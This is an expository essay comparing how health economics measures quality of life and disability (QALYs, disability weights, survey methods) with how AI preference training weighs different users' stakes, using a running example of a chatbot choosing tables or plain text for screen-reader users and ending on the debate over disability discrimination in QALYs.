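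A made-up example shows why. Suppose that untreated patients have a weight of 0.40 on the old scale and 0.55 on the new one, while successfully treated patients have weights of 0.80 and 0.82. Keeping an untreated patient alive for another year used to gain 0.40 QALYs and now gains 0.55. Treating her successfully for a year used to gain 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 QALYs and now gains only 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. Rating an illness as milder therefore raises the measured value of prolonging patients' lives and lowers that of relieving the illness.

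For the 11 treatments that only improve quality of life, the cost of each QALY rose by 61.4% on average. At that rate, a treatment that used to cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost about £32,000, though it works as well as before. Biz and colleagues converted old answers into new ones statistically, using data from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions, and their 39 decisions aren't a representative sample. But there is little doubt about the direction of the changes, because the QALY gain rose in all 17 cancer cases and fell in all 11 cases without longer survival.

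In the chatbot example, a 37.5% fall would reduce the screen-reader users' loss from 0.30 to 0.1875, just below the 0.19 needed to favor plain text. If the same change of instrument also shrank the other users' gain of 0.01 by 37.5%, the decision would stay the same, since only the ratio between the two matters. The British results give little reason to expect such a uniform change, because the new value set raised some gains and lowered others, depending on the kind of benefit.

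### The same condition in different surveys

The study behind the 2010 global disability weights found that people in different countries judged conditions much alike. The answers from each country's household survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled answers, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The later European survey found correlations between 0.855 and 0.944 from one country to another. But correlations can hide large differences. If one country's weights were all exactly half of another's, the correlation would still be perfect.

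Nomura and colleagues asked 37,318 people in Japan to make the same kind of comparisons. Of the 226 weights they could compare with the global ones, 55 differed by more than a factor of two, a larger error than the chatbot's developer can tolerate. Japanese respondents tended to rate injuries and hearing or sight loss as more severe, and mental illness and addiction as less severe. Kidney failure treated with dialysis had a weight of 0.278 in Japan and 0.571 globally.

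Some of these differences probably reflect culture or the health system, but others look like mistakes. In Japan, a moderate episode of infectious disease got a weight of 0.424, compared with 0.051 globally, but a severe episode in Japan got only 0.242. It is hard to think of values on which a moderate episode is worse than a severe one.

The Cape Town survey raises the same doubt more sharply. Neethling and colleagues interviewed 677 people in Lavender Hill, a suburb where most households lived on about $228 a month or less. The global weights accounted for only 44% of the variation in the local ones. An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.488 there and 0.043 in the global study. The higher weight could well be a sound judgement from people who depend on physical work and can't count on treatment. However, the same respondents' answers also implied that blindness was less severe than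 moderately poor sight, and that the loss of both arms, with treatment, was much less severe than the loss of one. Each person made only 15 comparisons, so each possible pair of the 51 conditions was compared about eight times on average, and chance must have played a large part in the results.

Residents also valued ten of the conditions by time trade-off, and the two methods gave very different disability weights:

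| Condition | Time trade-off | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.700 | 0.306 |
| Moderate dementia | 0.666 | 0.258 |
| Severely impaired sight | 0.170 | 0.374 |
| Loss of one leg, untreated | 0.052 | 0.504 |
| Moderate hearing loss | 0.038 | 0.357 |

Between 54 and 83 people valued each condition by time trade-off, so these figures are rough too. Even so, researchers who each used a different method would have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether losing a leg or having dementia is worse.

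Experts aren't obviously more consistent. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 studies and found weights for severe depression that ranged from 0.147 in Estonia to 0.83 in the Netherlands, though both countries had used panels of medical experts. The Dutch figure was for depression with psychotic symptoms, but the same Dutch study gave severe depression without them a weight of 0.76.

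The wording of the descriptions also affects the weights. When researchers revised the description of spinal cord injury to mention incontinence, and that of severe hearing loss to mention isolation, the weights rose. Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues (2026), in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*, argue that wording still distorts the weights for migraine and tension-type headache. Migraine has a weight of 0.441, almost 12 times the 0.037 for tension-type headache. The description of migraine includes throbbing pain and trouble with noise and movement. Many people with tension-type headache report these too, but the single sentence describing their condition omits them.

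A developer would face the same choice of words. It could describe what happens to a screen-reader user as "the table does not display well" or "the user cannot find out how much of the medicine to take", and raters would presumably judge the two descriptions very differently.

### Public, patients or experts

The researchers behind the first disability weights asked experts, and there is a good argument for doing so. A doctor or nurse who has followed hundreds of patients knows how several conditions develop over the years, while a member of the public may know a condition only from a 30-word description. But experts can share a view that few other people hold. Neethling and colleagues describe a study in Zimbabwe in which health professionals ranked 22 conditions much as the global panel of experts had, with a correlation of 0.912. The professionals' ranking correlated at only 0.341 with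 that of ordinary Zimbabweans.

In an earlier study, 241 health professionals, policymakers, disabled people and carers in 14 countries ranked 17 conditions. These groups differed significantly on five conditions, while countries differed on 13, which suggests that profession isn't always the main source of disagreement.

For the 2010 global study, researchers replaced the experts with 30,230 members of the public in 167 countries. The weight for paraplegia fell from 0.725 in the 1996 study to 0.440 if untreated and 0.047 if treated. Nobody can tell how much of that fall came from asking different people, because the researchers changed the question and the descriptions at the same time. The new respondents were also unrepresentative of the world's population, since more than half answered through a website, and 93% of those had been to college or university. *Escaping the metric-driven governance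 trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting weights only partly democratic and argues that people from poorer countries and disability advocates should take part in revising them.

One reason to ask the public is that taxpayers fund the health service and any of them might one day need it. Another is that a member of the public can value both migraine and paraplegia. If each group of patients valued only its own condition, researchers would have no common scale, because the two groups might use the numbers differently.

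Patients know what the condition is like, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders do. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that paraplegia is a heavy blow at first, but many people gradually adapt and their attention moves to the rest of their lives. Outsiders picture the wheelchair and forget about the friends, work and meals that haven't changed. But people who have had depression often judge it to be worse than the public does.

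Researchers have not settled how large the difference is. Wiedermann and Frick mention one meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found no significant difference between patients' values and the public's. A later, more extensive one found a difference.

There is also disagreement about how to interpret adaptation. People may rate their lives highly because they have learned new skills and found new interests, in which case they really are better off than an outsider imagines. But they may also give a high rating because they have stopped hoping for things that others take for granted, and the rating alone can't show which of these happened.

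Using patients' values wouldn't always help patients. Suppose the public gives a condition a quality weight of 0.6 and the people who have it give it 0.9. By the public's figure, curing a patient gains 0.4 QALYs a year and keeping one alive gains 0.6. By the patients' figure, the gains are 0.1 and 0.9. Using patients' values would therefore strengthen a patient group's case for funding life-saving treatment but weaken its case for funding a cure.

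Many health agencies have patients describe their own health in a questionnaire, then use a value set from the general public to turn the descriptions into weights. This is probably the best available compromise, because each group does what it is better placed to do. It fails when the questionnaire leaves out what matters most to the patients. Husøy and colleagues have data on 75,000 people from headache surveys around the world and think the data could support better weights, but they concede that using affected people's own reports would be a major change of method.

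### Raters who judge for other people

Most raters in AI training judge on behalf of other people, as the public does in a health survey, but they are usually told less about what those people experience. The British participants read a description of each health state, while a sighted rater comparing a table with plain text may never learn that screen readers garble the table.

Telling her that some users are blind might cause a different mistake. She may imagine how bad it would be to lose her sight and give the users an enormous stake, when their stake is only how much it matters to them which of two answers they get. But that stake isn't necessarily small just because the users have adapted to blindness. A blind user may rate her life at 0.95 and still be unable to find the dose of a medicine in a garbled table.

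Developers could divide the questions as health agencies do. They would ask screen-reader users what happens with each format, including how long they take to find the dose and how often they fail to find it. They would then ask a broad sample of users how much such delays and failures matter.

That works only if the sample has stable views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that many raters lack them. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores of up to 100, much as they would on a visual analogue scale. When one person scored the same or a very similar item more than once, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another gave one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the highest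 possible harm score, and gave a differently worded request for much the same thing a 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference, usually because there was nothing to have a preference about. In 14, the person seemed to have made up a view on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. All 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement.

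Health surveys have similar trouble, as the 21.6% of Japanese respondents who reversed their answer show. Random changes of mind have little effect on an average over thousands of people. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may be mechanical, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

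Removing inconsistent raters gives them a reliability weight of 0, and consistency is a poor guide to who understands the stakes. A sighted rater will pick the table every time, while a screen-reader user whose software reads some tables properly and garbles others may pick it one day and reject it the next. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect raters who steadily answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. They suggest other checks, such as interviews about how raters understood the task. Repeating a few items would still be worthwhile, because most RLHF datasets contain no repeats, so developers can't tell a firm view from a guess.

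Measuring the majority's stake may be even harder than measuring the minority's. The 95 sighted users each gain 0.01 from tables, which in a ten-year time trade-off means giving up about 37 days of life. Most people would probably refuse to give up any time for a neater layout. The developer would then record a gain of 0, and plain text would win even if the screen-reader users lost almost nothing. If the interviewer worked in steps of half a year, the smallest gain anyone could report would be 0.05. If all 95 reported it, tables would win by 4.75 to 1.50, because the small error in each person's figure would be multiplied by 95.

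A version of the person trade-off would avoid such tiny numbers. The developer could ask how many people would need to get a slightly clearer answer to make up for one person getting a garbled one. Any answer above 19 favours plain text. Some respondents would refuse to answer, as some do in health surveys, and the rest might well disagree with each other. If sighted users typically said 10 and screen-reader users said 50, the decision would again depend on whom the developer had asked.

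## Comparing what is at stake for different people on one scale

Even with a perfect record of each user's preferences, the chatbot's developer would still have to compare one user's stakes with another's. Plain text wins by 1.50 to 0.95 only if a screen-reader user's loss of 0.30 really is 30 times as large as a sighted user's gain of 0.01. Judging whether one person's gain or loss is larger than another's is called an interpersonal comparison. Stake weights depend on these comparisons because each weight is a ratio between two people's stakes. Yet many economists regard interpersonal comparisons as problematic or even forbidden, as Jakubczyk notes in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (2022).

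### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing unit

Harsanyi's theorem, which justifies adding up people's weighted utilities, starts from choices between gambles. Suppose that, as in a standard gamble, a user finds the middle of three answers exactly as good as a 70% chance of her best and a 30% chance of her worst. If the worst has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, the middle one has a utility of 0.7. But utilities of 0, 7 and 10 would describe her choices equally well, and so would 5, 12 and 15. Her choices show how the gaps between answers compare with one another, but not how large her whole scale is next to anybody else's.

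Roughly, because society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, its ranking can depend only on the members' utilities. For each member and for society, the utility of a 50-50 gamble is halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, because only functions of this form always turn halfway points into halfway points.

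The theorem doesn't determine the weights because each person's utilities have no fixed unit. Multiplying one user's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody chooses the units. If the developer multiplied the screen-reader users' utilities by 0.1, each of them would lose 0.03 instead of 0.30, and tables would win by 0.95 to 0.15 with equal weights. The new numbers would describe those users' own choices equally well.

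### What comparisons leave out

Raters in AI training usually pick one of two answers rather than choosing between gambles, so each choice shows only the direction of their preference. The Bradley-Terry formula infers the size of a preference from how consistently people choose, but that probably wouldn't be enough to let the five screen-reader users decide the matter. They could do so only if the sighted users cared so little about the layout that they picked tables less than about 53% of the time, and their votes nearly cancelled out. People who slightly prefer a neat table will probably pick it more often than that.

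*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a case with two groups. For example, 70% of people might gain 1 from an answer while the other 30% lose 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the answer 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so the answer wins about 51% of comparisons. Standard training gives it the higher score, although the answer makes people worse off by 2.3 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10). If the second group lost 1,000 instead of 10, the comparisons would look almost the same, because those people already reject the answer nearly every time.

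Aouad and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that training in effect multiplies each person's utilities by the average variance of their choices. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that goes the same way 95% of the time has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Someone whose choices all go the same way 95% of the time therefore has about a fifth of the weight of someone whose choices are all evenly split.

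Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits scores to agree in direction with as many recorded choices as possible, and so follows the majority on each pair. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the utilities of the chatbot's users are far from symmetric. Tables bring an average change of −0.0055, with 95 people slightly above that figure and five far below it. The sign estimator would still choose tables, because it follows the majority.

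### How much welfare can be lost

A better algorithm can't solve this in general. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage using a training method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method achieves only half the average utility that was possible.

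They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number β. At a β of 1, someone who gains the maximum possible from one answer picks it 73% of the time, and at a β of 4 she picks it 98% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

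This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when β is 4, and 5.0 when β is 10. The more reliably people choose the answer they prefer, the less we can tell from their choices how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses populations in which every comparison between two answers splits 50-50. Suppose β is 4 and 17% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the other 83% gain nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Between A and any other answer, the first group picks A 98.2% of the time and the second picks it 40.1% of the time, or 50% overall. Comparisons among the other answers also split 50-50 because everyone values those answers equally. A gives an average utility of 0.17 and each alternative gives 0.083, but the data doesn't distinguish A from the rest. With hundreds of possible answers, a developer would almost certainly choose a different one and lose about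 half of the possible benefit.

Some methods do much better than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in direct comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it reaches the lower bound. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β even when the model is free to drift from its starting point. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper bound if developers choose the pairs of answers unfavourably. But in a 2026 analysis by Oko and others, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) summarise in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if developers cap the fitted scores and draw both answers independently from the starting model. RLHF's worst results therefore depend partly on details that developers can change.

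Brodkey and colleagues address the conflict differently, by training one model that can vary its answers according to which groups a user belongs to. With one comparison from each person, the model achieves the best possible distortion bound within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If almost all members of a group have the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. A chatbot that knows which users are sighted could give them tables and give the others plain text, and nobody would need to compare their stakes.

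They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-served of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so training on everyone's pooled preferences was worse for the worst-served group than no training. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot might give.

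Brodkey and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer names the groups in advance and knows who belongs to them, both in training and in use. So a blind user has to disclose that she uses a screen reader, or the software has to detect it. Separate answers also don't help when people share one outcome, as when a program decides which of two patients gets a kidney.

The guarantees about welfare also assume utilities between 0 and 1 and a single β for everyone. Using a single β is itself an interpersonal comparison, because it treats people who choose equally consistently as having equally large stakes. Gölz and colleagues point out that if developers could observe each person making every comparison many times, the Bradley-Terry formula would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. Even then, a developer who used the same β for everyone would mistake a careful user's consistency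 for a larger stake.

### How health metrics fix the scale

Health economists solve the problem by stipulation. They set full health at 1 and being dead at 0 for every respondent, then give every patient in a health state the average value respondents assigned to that state. A violinist and a teacher who both report moderate pain and no other problems get the same quality weight, even if the pain ends only the violinist's career. A developer who copied this approach would assign the same loss from a garbled table to every screen-reader user, without needing to know how much any of them minded.

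Jakubczyk argues that setting being dead at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone doesn't make people comparable. He imagines two friends valuing the worst state on the EQ-5D health questionnaire, which Rachel puts at −1 and Ross at 0.5. The average is −0.25, which makes the state worse than being dead. But their views are symmetrical. Measured from full health, Rachel thinks the worst state is twice as great a loss as death, and Ross thinks death is twice as great a loss as the worst state. Rachel has more influence on the average only because losses are measured relative to death.

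Jakubczyk proposes instead setting each person's greatest possible loss to 1. For Rachel, the worst state then counts as a loss of 1 and death as 0.5, while for Ross, death counts as 1 and the worst state as 0.5. Each outcome has an average loss of 0.75, so the worst state is as bad as being dead and gets a weight of 0. With real survey data from Poland, this change raised the worst state's weight from −0.41 to −0.25. In a statistical model that allowed for respondents who would have gone below −1, the weight rose from −0.45 to −0.11. Curing someone of the worst state for a year would then gain 1.11 QALYs instead of 1.45, almost a quarter less, even though no respondent's answers had changed.

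A scale also may not need its zero at being dead. *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation* mentions an argument that neither health measurement nor the economic analysis of treatments strictly requires it. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* treats it as an extra step that only QALYs need, because they combine quality of life with length of life. The wellbeing scale in *Happy with Your Capabilities?* runs from no capabilities to full capabilities, and it is unclear where being dead would fall on it. A developer choosing between two page layouts doesn't need to trade quality of life against length of life, so it could use other fixed points, but it would have to justify treating them as equal for everyone.

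### Whether a convention is enough

The equal scale is therefore an ethical convention that no survey could have discovered. Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, argues that health metrics contain many more value choices than researchers usually admit, and finds at least eight in the DALYs of the Global Burden of Disease study. But he also distinguishes the values built into a measure from the values involved in using it. Someone who measures the floor area of several flats assumes that a square foot of cupboard is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen only if they then choose a flat by area alone.

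The square-foot analogy works well for health, because a year in full health can be the same amount of health for two people even if one of them enjoys it more. It works less well for stakes, because a stake is supposed to measure how much better or worse off somebody is. The dispute is then about whether one unit of stake is the same amount for Rachel as for Ross, so people have to make a value judgement before they can use the measure.

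The convention can still be useful. Schroeder quotes the health economist Alan Williams, who thought that ethical slogans stay ambiguous until somebody puts numbers on them. Only then can officials apply a rule consistently and others check how well they did. Elections rest on a similar convention, since we can give everyone one vote without first establishing that all voters care equally about the result. A public scale also prevents a person who reacts dramatically to everything from getting more care than a stoical person with the same illness.

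Developers who wanted a similar convention for AI behaviour could choose from several scales, and their choice of fixed points could easily reverse a decision.

### Candidate scales for AI behaviour

The simplest is to stretch or shrink each person's utilities so that her worst answer counts as 0 and her best as 1:

$$v_n(y) = \frac{u_n(y) - \text{lowest } u_n}{\text{highest } u_n - \text{lowest } u_n}$$

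If tables and plain text are the only options, every user then gains exactly 1 from the format she prefers. The totals change from 0.95 and 1.50 back to 95 and 5, so tables win.

Now suppose the developer adds a third answer, which gives a dangerously wrong dose and is 1 worse for each person than their favourite. Everyone's range is now 1, so sighted users again gain 0.01 from tables and screen-reader users lose 0.30. Plain text wins by 1.50 to 0.95, although nobody would choose the third answer. Stretching ranges is sensible only if the range covers much more than the options under discussion, as the range from full health to being dead does.

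Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) normalised people's preferences about heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They recruited 26 people from academic communities, who each compared about 40 pairs of possible results for the American transplant system. The results differed on six goals. The researchers inferred how much weight each participant gave each goal, scaled everyone's set of weights to the same overall size and averaged them. Life years gained per donor had the highest average weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28). The distance that hearts travel had the lowest (0.04).

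The scaling was unavoidable, since multiplying all of a person's weights by the same number leaves her choices unchanged. Zilberstein and colleagues say that averaging requires a common normalisation, but normalising removes any difference in how much people care overall. For example, a patient's true weights might be 8 for survival and 2 for distance, and an administrator's 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 8.1 for survival and 2.9 for distance. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the patient's become 0.8 and 0.2, and the averages are 0.45 for survival and 0.55 for distance, so the administrator's mild preference decides the policy.

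Equal influence is defensible in that study because the participants were judging what a public system should achieve, not reporting their own stakes. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy that reached 95% of the best possible score on the averaged goals, compared with 66% for the existing policy. Those percentages measure agreement with the 26 participants' normalised average, so we can't infer from them whether the patients with most to lose would agree.

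Life satisfaction would cover more of life than health does. Surveys ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and some economists multiply the ratings by years to get a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) object that the scale has no natural unit. A step from 6 to 7 may mean different things to different people, but researchers routinely average the scores as if it meant the same to everyone.

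To check how people used the life satisfaction scale, researchers asked 300 people in Britain to rate five imaginary lives, from someone with a job she loves and close friends to someone too ill to work and always lonely. If one respondent gives the middle life a 7 and another gives it a 5, they probably use the numbers differently. Researchers can adjust for that if they assume both respondents imagined much the same life. Three of the five lives had no health problems, so all three would have a quality weight of 1. Life satisfaction ratings can therefore capture differences that QALYs miss.

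Participants also chose between gambles over such lives, for themselves and for society. Most were averse to risk, and they were more averse to inequality between people than to risks of their own. Averaging satisfaction scores would therefore misrepresent their views, since for most a step near the bottom of the scale mattered more than an equal step near the top. For the chatbot, the larger obstacle is that a table would change hardly anyone's satisfaction with life as a whole. The scale would suit effects that build up over months, such as a chatbot leaving a lonely person more isolated.

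Willingness to pay measures everyone's stakes in money, but a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose 95 sighted users would each pay 10p a month for tables, and 5 screen-reader users would each pay £3 for plain text. Plain text wins by £15 to £9.50. If the screen-reader users had half the income and could offer only £1.50 each, tables would win by £9.50 to £7.50, even though garbled tables would cause them just as much trouble. The developer could correct for income, but only by deciding how much more a pound is worth to a poorer user, which is another interpersonal comparison.

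The developer can avoid most of these problems by using QALYs only for harms to health. Suppose that garbled tables give each screen-reader user a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a wrong dose, and that a wrong dose takes away half a QALY on average. The five screen-reader users then lose 0.0025 QALYs in total, or a little less than a day in full health. Plain text might also cause mistakes among the 95 sighted users. If it gives each of them an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong dose, they lose about 0.0005 QALYs in total, and plain text is still safer. If the extra chance is 1 in 10,000, they lose about 0.0048, and tables are safer.

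A developer can measure error rates like these without asking anyone how strongly they feel, and can take the value of the harm from a published value set. This is the most promising use of health metrics here, but it is narrow. The pleasure of a neat layout has no value in QALYs, so even the smallest risk to health would outweigh any amount of convenience. QALYs also can't help with answers about politics, jokes or homework, where nobody's health is at stake.

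### Who gains by exaggerating

People who answer health surveys have little power or reason to distort the results, an advantage that AI developers would lose if they asked users about their own stakes. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* explains that in Britain and many other countries, members of the public value imaginary health states. The new British survey has about 118 valuations per state, so a respondent who gave a state −1 when she thought it deserved 0.5 would lower its average by only about 0.013. She would also have little reason to do so, because she would probably never have the condition.

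According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, patients who rate their own health may deliberately underrate it, because policymakers may then give their group more attention or a treatment may look more cost-effective. Chatbot users would have a similar reason to exaggerate their stakes if the size they reported affected the model. Capping reports at 1 wouldn't help much, because everybody with a preference would have a reason to report 1, and tables would win by 95 to 5 again.

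Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one family of rules removes this incentive. For each question, every participant says which of two answers she prefers but not how strongly, so she can't exaggerate. The rule may combine these votes in any way, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it and the model follows a unanimous vote. Nobody can gain by lying, because a false vote can only move that question's result away from what the voter wants and has no effect on any other question.

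This kind of rule protects against exaggeration by discarding how much each person stands to gain or lose, which is the information a stake weight needs. A voter who would lose 0.30 and one who would gain 0.01 submit the same kind of vote. Ordinary RLHF approaches this kind of rule as raters become perfectly consistent, so ignoring the strength of preferences also gives it some resistance to exaggeration. The proof assumes that a fixed set of features can describe everyone's preferences and that the developer knows roughly which questions users will ask.

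However, the rule can give votes different weights for different people and questions, as long as the weights don't depend on what participants report. For example, a developer could independently study how much harm garbled tables do and give each screen-reader user's vote a weight of 30 on questions about layout. Plain text would win by 150 to 95, and no voter could change the result by overstating her loss. This is close to what health economists do when they assign the same published value to every patient in a given health state. But a sighted user who wanted more influence could claim to use a screen reader, so the developer would have to check who really does.

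## Whether QALYs discriminate against disabled people

Giving every patient in a health state the same published value stops people from exaggerating their own stakes. But someone with an unchanging condition is then assigned the same low value in every decision about her care.

Suppose a drug gives each of two women ten more years of life. The first has a lifelong spinal condition and a quality weight of 0.6, so she gains 6 QALYs. The second has a weight of 0.851, which *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues, 2026) uses as the average for the American population, so she gains 8.51. An insurer willing to spend $100,000 per QALY would pay up to $600,000 for the first woman's treatment and $851,000 for the second's.

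The 0.6 formally applies to a health state rather than a person, since the second woman would get the same weight if she developed the condition. But the first woman's condition is permanent, so the weight has the same effect on her as a weight on her as a person. Both women gain ten years, and hers count for only about seven-tenths as much as the second woman's.

### Longer lives and better lives

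Whether a low quality weight hurts a patient depends on what the treatment does. If we ignore discounting, the gain has two parts:

$$\text{QALYs gained} = t\,(q_1 - q_0) + e\,q_1$$

Here t is the number of years the patient would have lived anyway and e is the number of years the treatment adds. Her quality weight is $q_0$ without treatment and $q_1$ with it.

The first part covers improvements in quality of life, where a low starting point doesn't put patients at a disadvantage. Steven Pearson made this point to the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the American president and Congress, for its 2019 report *Quality Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with a Disability*. Pearson was then president of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices in the United States. He said that a comparison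 between a drug that adds 0.1 and one that adds 0.2 comes out the same whether patients start at 0.3 or at 0.8. A low starting point can even help, because someone at 0.95 can gain only 0.05.

The second part covers the extra years, which count only at the weight the patient can reach. *Does a patient's health potential affect the social valuation of health services?* uses the term "health potential" for the best health a patient can achieve. A permanent impairment lowers it. Under one set of British weights, someone who can't walk but is otherwise in perfect health scores at most 0.336, according to *QALYs and ambulatory status* (2022). Ten extra years would therefore gain her at most 3.36 QALYs.

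Many treatments both improve quality of life and extend life. For example, a treatment might raise a disabled patient's quality weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and another patient's from 0.85 to 0.90, when each would have lived ten more years without it. If it also adds two years of life, the disabled patient gains 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 QALYs and the other patient gains 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. If it adds ten years, the disabled patient gains 8 and the other gains 9.5. The two patients gain the same amount if it adds five years.

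A treatment may also work less well for disabled patients. In *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a health service that can treat only one of two groups of ten people. One group has one disabled member and the other has five. Treatment adds 20 years of life for each patient without a disability and 15 for each patient with one, and each year counts as 1 QALY for the former and 0.8 for the latter. The first group would gain 192 QALYs and the second 160. If the service counted years without adjusting for quality, the totals would be 195 and 175. So 20 of the 32 QALYs separating the groups reflect shorter survival, and the quality weight adds the other 12.

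Nielsen argues that taking shorter survival into account is easier to justify than taking lower quality of life into account. A sceptic can answer that years matter only because of what they contain. Still, a doctor can observe how long patients live, while a quality weight such as 0.8 is based on other people's judgements of those patients' lives.

### Double jeopardy

The best-known objection to QALYs comes from the philosopher John Harris. In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), he accepted using them to choose between treatments for one patient, but objected to using them to choose between patients. If I would rather have one healthy year than three in severe discomfort, a doctor who offers me the healthy year is doing what I want. But it doesn't follow that the doctor should save you for one healthy year instead of saving me for three uncomfortable ones, because my preference was only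 about my own life and I never agreed that yours should come first.

Harris then imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, and a patient with an illness who would have about five years in perfect health before dying. Both want to live as long as they can. If treating the second patient yields more QALYs, a service that maximises QALYs will save that patient, and so treat the accident victim's wish to live as worth less. Harris calls this double jeopardy. Misfortune first leaves someone with a poor quality of life, and the service then denies her life-saving treatment because of it.

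Harris argued instead that everyone's life matters equally. In this view, a health service should save as many lives as it can, and when it can't save everyone, it should choose without preferring people who have better or longer lives ahead of them. Harris admitted having no satisfactory method for making that choice. Another problem is that the principle appears to give someone who would live for another month the same claim to a donated heart as someone who would live for forty years.

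Alan Williams replied in the same issue of the journal. He argued that equal improvements in health should count equally, and that a health service should provide an improvement unless doing so prevents a greater one for somebody else. Patients' claims therefore differ only because their capacity to benefit differs. On this view, nobody undervalues the woman with a quality weight of 0.6, because the drug does less for her. Harris would say that the drug gives each woman what she most wants, ten more years of her own life. More accurate quality weights wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what counts as the same benefit.

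In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) tried to identify what was sound in Harris's objection and then answer it. They agreed that, other things being equal, saving people without a permanent disability gains more QALYs. They also pointed out that people in poor health usually have an advantage when a treatment improves quality of life, according to *QALYs and the original position*, a set of Pomona College course notes on the debate.

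For the life-saving cases, Singer and colleagues used the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule without knowing which patient they will turn out to be. They argued that self-interested people would want the health service to save whoever has most to gain from living. In one of their examples, Otto and Richard need the same heart. Otto would live 20 years with it and Richard 38, both in full health.

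A calculation in the course notes supports the argument. A person behind the veil has an even chance of being either man. If the heart always goes to Richard, she can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 QALYs. If a coin toss decides, each man has a 50% chance of getting the heart, so she can expect 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38 = 14.5 QALYs. The same calculation for the two women gives about 4.3 QALYs if the drug goes to the woman at 0.851 and 3.6 if a coin toss decides.

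Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, rejected the whole approach. According to the course notes, his main replies were that everyone has an equal interest in staying alive and that people behind a veil could in principle choose something unjust, such as slavery. He also noted that Rawls expected people to choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. That point doesn't help Harris when there is only one heart to transplant, because somebody dies under either rule. It would support him when a service has to choose between kidney dialysis for a few people and hip replacements for many, since dying is worse than living with a painful hip.

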